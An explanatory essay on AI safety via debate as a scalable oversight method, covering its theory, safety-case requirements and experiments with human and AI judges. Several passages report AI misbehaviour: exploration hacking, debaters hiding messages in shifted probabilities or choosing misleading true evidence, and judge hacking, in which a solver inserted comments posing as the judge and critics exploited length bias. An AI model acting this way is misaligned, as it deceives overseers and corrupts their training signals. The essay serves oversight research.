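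Another approach is to show people the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. A tool for the trustees could set out the statute's exceptions beside the facts in the trust's accounts, and show the memorandum's conclusion only after the trustees had written down which exceptions might apply. They would still need help with any exceptions they couldn't understand.

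## How debate is meant to let a weaker judge decide

A critic that lists possible problems with a tax memorandum has no opponent, so the trustees have to work out for themselves which problems are real. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding one. Two AI systems argue about a question before a human judge who knows less than they do:

1. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
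2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount, so the two gain nothing by helping each other.

Debate is mainly a way of training AI. If it works, the system learns to give answers that would survive a challenge. It can then answer users without a debate, so the trustees might never see one. A reward model trained on the judges' decisions would decide most of the training debates.

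The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In Irving and colleagues' example, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat but the judge cannot. One debater truthfully says that a small patch is the cat's green eye. The other, arguing that the animal is a dog, says the patch is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there should be more green just above or below it, and the liar has to explain why there isn't. Each lie needs another to support it, until the debaters disagree about a single point in the picture, which the judge can look at.

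### A dispute about seven months in Lisbon

Take the memorandum that overlooks the rule about beneficiaries who live abroad. One AI system, the defender, argues that the memorandum is right, and the other, the challenger, argues that it is wrong. (The tax rules here are invented.)

The challenger says one beneficiary spent seven months in Lisbon, so the trust should have withheld tax from that person's $30,000 share. The defender replies that the rule covers only non-residents, and this beneficiary kept a home in the country. The challenger answers that anyone who spends more than 183 days of the tax year abroad is a non-resident, even if they keep a home in the country. The defender says the 183-day test applies only to people who have emigrated.

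They now disagree about one clause, and the challenger quotes it: "An individual who is outside the country for more than 183 days in a tax year is non-resident for that year." The clause doesn't mention emigration, so the judge rules for the challenger.

The judge didn't have to read the six-page memorandum or know that the rule existed. The challenger already suspected where the error lay, and such a suspicion is what people checking AI work most often lack. The debate stayed short because it followed one line of argument. The defender never disputed the seven months, so the judge could take them as agreed. Refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win here, whereas a speaker in competitive debating has to answer all of them.

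The judge needs a copy of the statute that neither system can alter. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the evidence a debater reveals cannot itself be a lie.

### What debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a theorem in which a computer program takes the place of the human judge. For any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The terms mean the following:

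- Polynomial means limited to a fixed power of the question's length, like the number of steps in a quick check for NP. A polynomial-time judge is quick in that sense.
- PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- Optimal play means that each side always makes the statement that serves it best against the best possible replies.

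More statements let the same judge settle harder questions:

| Statements the judge hears | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work it out alone | P |
| One | Some statement convinces the judge | NP |
| Two | Some statement convinces the judge whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | The side arguing for "yes" can always win | PSPACE |

The last row follows from an older result that every PSPACE question can be written as a game of this form.

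Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose the defender says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The challenger asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so if the defender's two counts add up to its total, at least one must be wrong. The challenger picks a wrong one, and the defender has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, only one number is left. The judge has done about 20 additions and now checks whether that number is prime.

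Irving and colleagues call such results analogies, since they don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a debate can settle questions the judge couldn't settle alone, provided the debaters are strong enough and the judge follows the rules perfectly.

### Finding one false step among a million

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their main method is cross-examination, in which one side writes out every step and the other points to a false one.

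They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose the defender says that a circuit's final output is 0.

1. The defender writes down the output of every gate.
2. The challenger names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If the defender's own list ends in 1, the challenger can point to that instead.
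3. The judge reads the number of the gate, then three bits: the gate's output and its two inputs.
4. The judge applies the rule for that type of gate. If an AND gate has inputs 1 and 0 and the defender wrote 1 as its output, the defender loses. If the gate is correct, the challenger loses.

If the inputs are right and every gate is correct, the final output must be correct too, so a false answer always contains at least one false gate. If every gate is correct, the challenger has no error to identify.

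Giving each of *s* gates its own number takes log₂(*s*) bits, so the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, that is 23 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit, so a trillion gates require about 43.

No method could do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^*k* different positions in the question. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading about 20 bits.

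Debaters can also cross-examine the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, the defender can write out every step of the judge's ruling, and the challenger can point to a false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for any question in PSPACE, the judge needs to read at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

To use this method on the memorandum, somebody would first have to write the tax rules as a fixed procedure. If that procedure had 1,000 steps, about ten bits would identify any one of them. The defender couldn't skip an exception, because the procedure would require an answer for each one. But a tax lawyer would have to write the procedure, and it would omit any exception the lawyer forgot.

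The 23-bit result assumes that every step is exactly right or wrong, that the judge never errs on the step checked, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Even rare errors by the judge can matter, because the challenger chooses which step the judge checks. Suppose a human judge would wrongly reject five of the 1,000 steps. If steps were chosen at random, the judge would make this mistake only 0.5% of the time, but a challenger that can predict these errors can pick one of the five steps and win every time.

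### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power and may not find the false step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this happened when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could break a wrong answer into many plausible claims. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could find the false claim. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, one was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

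RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that ordinary computers cannot factor, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can claim that it has no factor other than 1 below some number *X*, and none between *X* and the number's square root. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent may be unable to say which, because knowing that would be a step towards finding a factor.

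The honest debater can only guess, and the dishonest one then splits the chosen range again. After 20 splits, the honest debater has about a one in a million chance of having picked the false claim every time. Otherwise the judge checks a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. They had more trouble telling the physics arguments from honest ones, and they give a general recipe for building such arguments. A debater defending a false claim *F* picks another claim *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, and each round doubles the number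 of claims but leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

If a judge rejected long arguments even when nobody had found a flaw, a dishonest challenger could defeat a correct one by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

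### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the defender to write out the complete argument in steps a person could check. As with the circuit, the challenger names one faulty step, and people judge only that step. A defender claiming that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the argument were about a legal contract, the human raters would see a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

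The cola test needed only one prover, but debate needs two. The 2023 paper explains that the main theorems about single provers fail when the judge relies on a source of answers that nobody can write out as explicit rules, such as human judgement. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem.

The method also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. For each study, the defender predicts what share of people would call it flawed. If the defender says three quarters and the challenger objects, human raters judge the study. The defender wins if the share of raters who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

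For this to work, a small shift in people's opinions must not change the final answer much. The number of ratings needed depends on how sensitive the answer is to such shifts, but not on how long the argument is. Even if a shift in opinion changes the probability of the final answer by no more than the size of the shift, the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof uses very cautious constants, and a practical version would have to work with far fewer ratings.

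More ratings don't correct a mistake that most raters share, and the 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions. The paper also requires an argument short enough to write out in full, which rules out the very long arguments that the PSPACE theorem covers.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to splitting an argument into parts, but no longer expects the challenger to know which part is false. It replaces the challenger with an estimator, which only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

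1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that it is right.
2. The prover breaks the answer into a few smaller claims that would together establish it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
4. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. The prover then breaks that claim down in the same way. It gains if the estimator's new probabilities show that it was right about the direction, and loses if they show the opposite. The larger the discrepancy, the more it gains or loses.
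6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose a false answer rests on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that the answer is wrong. If the prover picks a claim and challenges the 90% estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the claim is true and loses 0.9 in the other. Its average gain is zero, so it doesn't benefit from hiding the flaw.

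But a dishonest estimator could treat a correct answer the same way. If all ten claims are true and the estimator gives each a 90% chance, the prover can gain only 0.1 by objecting to any one of them. The estimator therefore loses little by rejecting a correct answer, because small doubts about each claim add up to a large doubt about the whole answer.

The paper therefore adds a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being changed from true to false or the reverse, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. A low ρ means that small errors in the parts have little effect on the whole. Compare two arguments with ten parts:

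- The conclusion needs all ten claims to be true. If each has a 10% chance of being false, it's possible that exactly one is always false, so the conclusion always fails. This gives a ρ of 10.
- Nine of ten studies found that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies found this. At least four of the nine would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that four or more are wrong is at most 22.5%, even if their errors are related. This gives a ρ of 2.25.

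The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 58 debates for the drug argument and 100,000 for the other. The prover also can split a claim into only a few parts at a time, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. In the corrected version of July 2026, stability is necessary for debate to be useful but not for it to be safe. Even if the argument is unstable, an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a prover with a wrong answer. If an argument is correct but too unstable, the prover loses and the user gets no answer.

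The paper gives legal arguments as an example of reasoning that is usually stable. That may be true of a court case in which many witnesses agree, but it isn't true of the tax memorandum. If the law has 60 exceptions and any one would change the tax, the conclusion that none applies depends on 60 claims and has a ρ of 60. Unless the prover finds a more robust way to argue the point, the trustees may get no answer even though the system has the right one. The paper suggests that future methods could use Lean for claims that need exact proof and debate for those that rest on uncertain evidence.

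### What else would have to go right

The alignment team at UK AISI began by studying how to train honest AI through scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research and wants to rule out sabotage, such as false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a report, and starts again from a clean state. Four things must hold:

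1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies. This requires evidence that neither has avoided trying certain winning arguments in order to stop training from reinforcing them, which researchers call exploration hacking.
2. When both debaters use their best strategies, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases. This requires a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments, and human judges who are reliable enough on the questions that reach them.
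3. The error rate stays below a set limit once the system is in use and the questions change. Training therefore continues during use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case from this sketch. In particular, they did not know how to get robust evidence against exploration hacking. The fourth requirement also limits the argument to uses that can tolerate a few errors, which may include tax advice but not controlling an aircraft.

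A system could meet the second requirement and still mislead people. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often choose between true arguments that would all win. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance is to blame, even though nobody asked the judge to decide the cause. Similarly, an AI system could defend a correct memorandum with true statements chosen to make the trustees distrust their accountant.

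Holland and colleagues analyse hidden messages in the 2023 form of debate, where the defender states a probability at each step. The defender can convey a message by shifting every probability slightly in one direction. Each shift is too small for the challenger to win by objecting, but the message becomes clearer over many steps. Their partial remedy is to let the challenger object to a consistent shift across many steps. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a shift about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single step, but it gives the judge more work. They studied how much information such messages can carry in a mathematical model, and did not test whether the messages change people's minds.

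### When the last step takes professional judgement

The Lisbon dispute came down to a clause that anyone could read. Irving and colleagues suggest that a lay judge might even settle a step containing words the judge doesn't understand. If both systems agree that every "accumulation distribution" is a "Class B payment", and that the March payment was an accumulation distribution, the judge can conclude that it was a Class B payment without knowing what either term means. They expect readers to be uneasy about this, and ask whether people are good at such reasoning in practice or whether they could miss a hidden flaw.

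Some legal disputes require weighing several pieces of evidence, rather than just checking a clause or a simple inference. Suppose the systems disagree about whether the March payment was income or capital, and the courts decide this by weighing the payment's purpose, how often the trust makes such payments and the wording of the deed. A layman can check how often the trust paid and what the deed says, but may not know which matters more. One system could propose how to weigh the evidence, and the other could challenge any part of the proposal. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when the weights of the pieces of evidence can simply be added together, but they don't know whether it works in general.

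Barnes and Christiano describe the same difficulty for experts, who can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to explain it in steps that a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. A tax lawyer who has handled 200 payments of this type may be right to call this one capital, but each attempt to explain why may rely on another judgement that the trustees can't make. Buhl and colleagues' safety case narrows the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgements.

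The accounting firm could have a tax lawyer judge the last step. If settling one disputed point in each memorandum took 15 minutes, the 3,000 memoranda would take 750 hours instead of the 9,000 needed to read them all, so one lawyer could finish in less than half a year. The lawyer would still need the experience to tell income from capital, and some way to gain it.

The lawyer would also see only the points on which the two systems disagree. If both miss an exception, it won't come up in the debate. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Gemini and Sonnet often made the same mistakes. Debaters, unlike those models, would be trained to find each other's mistakes, but training can't reward a challenger for an objection it never makes.

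## What debate experiments have found

The theorems about debate assume a judge who follows the rules perfectly and debaters who always make their best move. Experiments test debate with judges who misread arguments and start with opinions. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed for one answer, though the judge can sometimes ask questions.

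Early experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Writers who had read a story argued for two possible answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. Each judge then had 90 seconds to read the arguments and skim the story. Quotations from the story made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

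The two sides had not answered each other in the earlier experiment, so the same team added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

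Results improved when researchers hid the story from the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people who knew a story debate it, and the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped when the debaters were AIs. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when AI debaters had practiced against copies of themselves.

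In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested debate on tasks such as maths and programming, where a weaker AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) of how well oversight works when an AI system is stronger than its overseer. Engels and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, in four games: debate, a party game about hidden identities, finding sabotage in computer code, and a war game. For the same gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

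### Why hidden text makes debate look better

One of the story questions asks whether an alien ship is mainly concerned with delivering its passengers unharmed to its master or to bounty hunters. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess until one debater quotes the machine on board: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." The judge now has the answer, but mainly because the debater supplied a sentence the judge hadn't seen. A search tool that found the same sentence might have helped as much.

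When the judge already has the text, quotations help less, and debate has to help the judge reason about evidence that everyone can see, which is harder. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than better checking.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also overstate debate's advantage. In many experiments, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who knows nothing and always believes the consultant is right only half the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be too, and debate would have a much higher score to beat.

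The tax memorandum contains both kinds of problem. The trustees have never heard of the rule about beneficiaries who live abroad, so a debater who quotes it tells them something new, as with the hidden sentence. But whether the March payment was income or capital depends on documents that everyone in the dispute has already read. Debate's success with hidden stories is therefore encouraging for the missed exception, but it is little evidence of whether debate would help with the March payment.

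### People judging unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few were likely to know about. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong. About half the participants started with a false general belief of this sort.

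In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two answers, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain, but people became more confident.

After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) chose the right answer, up from 38 (41%) before it. That is still poor for a choice between two answers, where guessing would be right half the time, and more than half of the improvement only brought the judges up to that level. With so few judges, a 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so the experiment shows that debate improved their answers but not that it made them more accurate than guessing.

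The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance between groups of 92 and 80 people, so the result doesn't clearly show that debate beats consultancy either.

More confident judgements were more often right, but they were still not dependable. Carro and colleagues combined the debate data with data from people who later discussed their answers in groups, and found that judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgements reached that level.

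A weak judge can still be useful in training. A reward model trained on the decisions of judges who are right 57.6% of the time would score a right answer about 0.3 higher than a wrong one. With a tax lawyer who is right 90% of the time, the gap would be 2.2. At 41.3%, the judges' accuracy before the debate, the model would score the right answer about 0.35 lower than the wrong one. So debate could turn a harmful training signal into a weakly helpful one, unless most judges fall for the same false argument.

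### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Training a debater to win rewards whatever persuades the judge, even if it has no bearing on the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this could matter by having 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used slanted rhetoric, such as jargon, padding or faulty logic. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

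The slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would have sided with the debater who used it. Judges could earn a bonus for naming the real culprit, so they had a reason to look past the style.

All four types of rhetoric seemed to have a similar effect, but there were too few judges to establish an effect for any one type. Liu and colleagues kept only debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may well have less effect. But training a debater also selects for whatever sways the judge. In a real debate, both sides could learn the same tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out. The experiment didn't test this because only one side used them.

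### Voting and discussion among judges

One possible defence is to use a jury. Carro and colleagues calculated how often small groups of people would have made the right two-way choice by voting. After the debate, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. That was the highest figure for any method with human judges, though it still means more than a third of the choices were wrong.

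Most of that rise came from reading the debate. Individual judges in the combined data were right 61.3% of the time after reading it, so majority voting added about one point and weighting the votes by confidence added about three more.

Voting could in principle do much better. If each judge is right 61.3% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right 67% of the time, a majority of seven 73%, and a majority of 101 about 99%. But people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. On a question where a misleading argument leaves each judge with a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges would be right only about 2% of the time. Adding judges therefore reduces the effect of random mistakes but makes a wrong verdict more likely when an argument misleads most of them.

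Discussion didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% after they read the debate and 62.2% after they talked it over. Juries of AI models were sometimes less accurate after discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels that didn't need a consensus, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time.

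This pattern reversed in panels of seven different AI models, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave those judges different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or personas helped. They instructed all the AI judges to start from either a true or a false belief, which may explain some of the stubbornness.

### AI models as judges

Most training debates would have AI judges. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for single AI judges without assigned beliefs. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance might explain that drop. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

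Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their setup, a stronger model solves a problem, and a copy of it acts as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. All three models have access to the problem and the solution.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. If the solver is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate without having checked anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The judge that approves everything scores only 38 out of 100. The table gives their scores, including maths results they added in June 2026 in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

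| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Solution only | With the solver's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
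| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the original experiment, on logic and code, debate beat the solver's own defence for three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points depending partly on the prompt. The gains came mainly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. This matters in training because each wrong solution the judge accepts teaches the model a mistake.

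According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. A critic might point out, for example, that a program fails on a particular input. Judges in the three successful pairings worked through such claims, while those in the other two mostly reported that the critic disagreed. Because there were only five pairings, this explanation remains a hypothesis with some support. General ability could also explain the result, since the successful pairings were the most capable ones.

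The judge Qwen3.5-35B relied heavily on its critic even in a successful pairing. Its recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was about 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from accepting a better-informed critic's judgment without checking it. Trustees who did the same would do well only as long as the critic was honest.

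One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further replies added little. A solution, a critique and a verdict may be enough for someone who only wants a better check on a finished answer.

The maths results also show why the choice of comparison matters. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 75.0 when it saw the solution alone, 68.2 with the solver's defence, and 74.6 with debate. Debate beat the defence only because the defence had misled the judge, and it did no better than showing the judge the solution alone.

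Elasky and colleagues accept that their form of debate is not adversarial, since the critic may agree with the solver. A commenter on their online post made the same objection, calling it only a judge with some extra help. The experiment tests an informed second opinion. It does not show what a critic would do if training rewarded it for every solution the judge rejected.

### What happens when debaters train to win

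A model trained against an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task. Researchers call this judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. The main hope for debate is that an opponent will expose the trick before the judge rewards it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the ratings. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition maths problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. The training reward depended on the judge's verdicts. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

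Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers rose and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's checks also became shallower, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which won whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts and the solver's answers both stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers.

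The two-point gain at the peak is small. What happened after the peak matters more, because on a task with no answer key, a developer can't see accuracy start to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much safer to use than one that reaches almost the same peak and then declines.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to a blog post about the work by Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The team fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but a short limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities. Kenton and colleagues think that training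 with debate leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton would tolerate a dishonest critic because users would see only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts. The comparison works only if bad critiques don't crowd out good ones.

In another, less encouraging experiment, the team rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether by supporting the solution or attacking it. When they trained the critic only to say which solutions were right, it learned to do so reasonably well, but it learned to persuade the judge only slowly. A debater may be able to identify the right answer and still struggle to make a weak judge accept it, which limits how far one can rely on lies being easier to refute than to tell.

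### Critics that win unfairly and solvers that still improve

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver also improved during training, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to make harsh, baseless attacks. In one version, the critic agreed with the solver at first and then attacked the solution in its final turn.

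A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse, because training compares the solver's attempts with one another and needs only a difference in how the judge treats right and wrong solutions. For example, if a judge goes from accepting 80% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones to accepting 30% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones, the solver wins far less often, but a right solution is still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. The training signal disappears only if the critic gets the judge to accept both equally often.

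The two experiments differ in ways that probably affected the results. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells's team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning. The DeepMind problems left the model more to learn, and the word limits restrained the critic. In both experiments, though, the solver improved and the critic looked for weaknesses in the judge.

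It is less clear whether the critic needs to train at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favouring the ones the judge liked best, with stronger selection standing in for more training. On programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain.

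Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. One possible explanation is that a long training run gives a solver thousands of chances to find a way around a fixed critic, while picking the best of ten or twenty solutions gives it little chance. Arcadia Alignment also suggest that training the critic may matter only under more pressure from the solver than they applied. Their main experiments used 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit from training the critic.

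### How fast a judge gives way

If debate only delays judge hacking, it matters what determines how quickly the hacking happens. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the pace depends on the gap between the two or only on the quality of the judge. Wang trained two small models on school maths problems against several judges, with no critic.

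Most of the judges soon accepted far more answers than they should have. In one pairing, the judge's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% while the share of right answers fell from 33% to 25%. Even the strongest judge in the main group accepted a solution that correctly calculated that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Better judges were fooled less deeply. In the two comparisons Wang had planned, the judge's size advantage over the model it was judging did not explain how quickly it was fooled. For example, a judge about six times as large as its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge that was only about five times as large as its model. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters more than its size advantage, but with 12 pairings, Wang couldn't separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also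 at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case that worries people most, in which the judge is weaker than the model.

Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that replies help weak judges. When they prevented their judge from reasoning at length, its accuracy fell sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic restored much of the loss. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they tested finished models rather than models being trained to beat the judge. Replies may matter more when the critic has learned to make convincing but false criticisms.

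### Why the results differ

Differences in what the judges knew explain much of the early disagreement. Debate helped judges who couldn't read the story but did little for those who could. Carro and colleagues' human participants lacked facts about the subject, and the debaters supplied some. The AI judges in the same study probably knew most of those facts from training, which would explain why they gained less.

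But supplying facts only works if the judge can use them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not by too much. Debaters who know no more than the judge have nothing to add, and the judge may not be able to follow or check debaters who are much stronger. This fits the results for the weak open models, which lost accuracy after reading debates. It fits the results for people less well, because they improved even though the debaters may have outmatched them by more than they did some of the AI judges. People and AI models also differ in more than ability, and nobody has yet varied the gap between debater and judge while keeping everything else the same.

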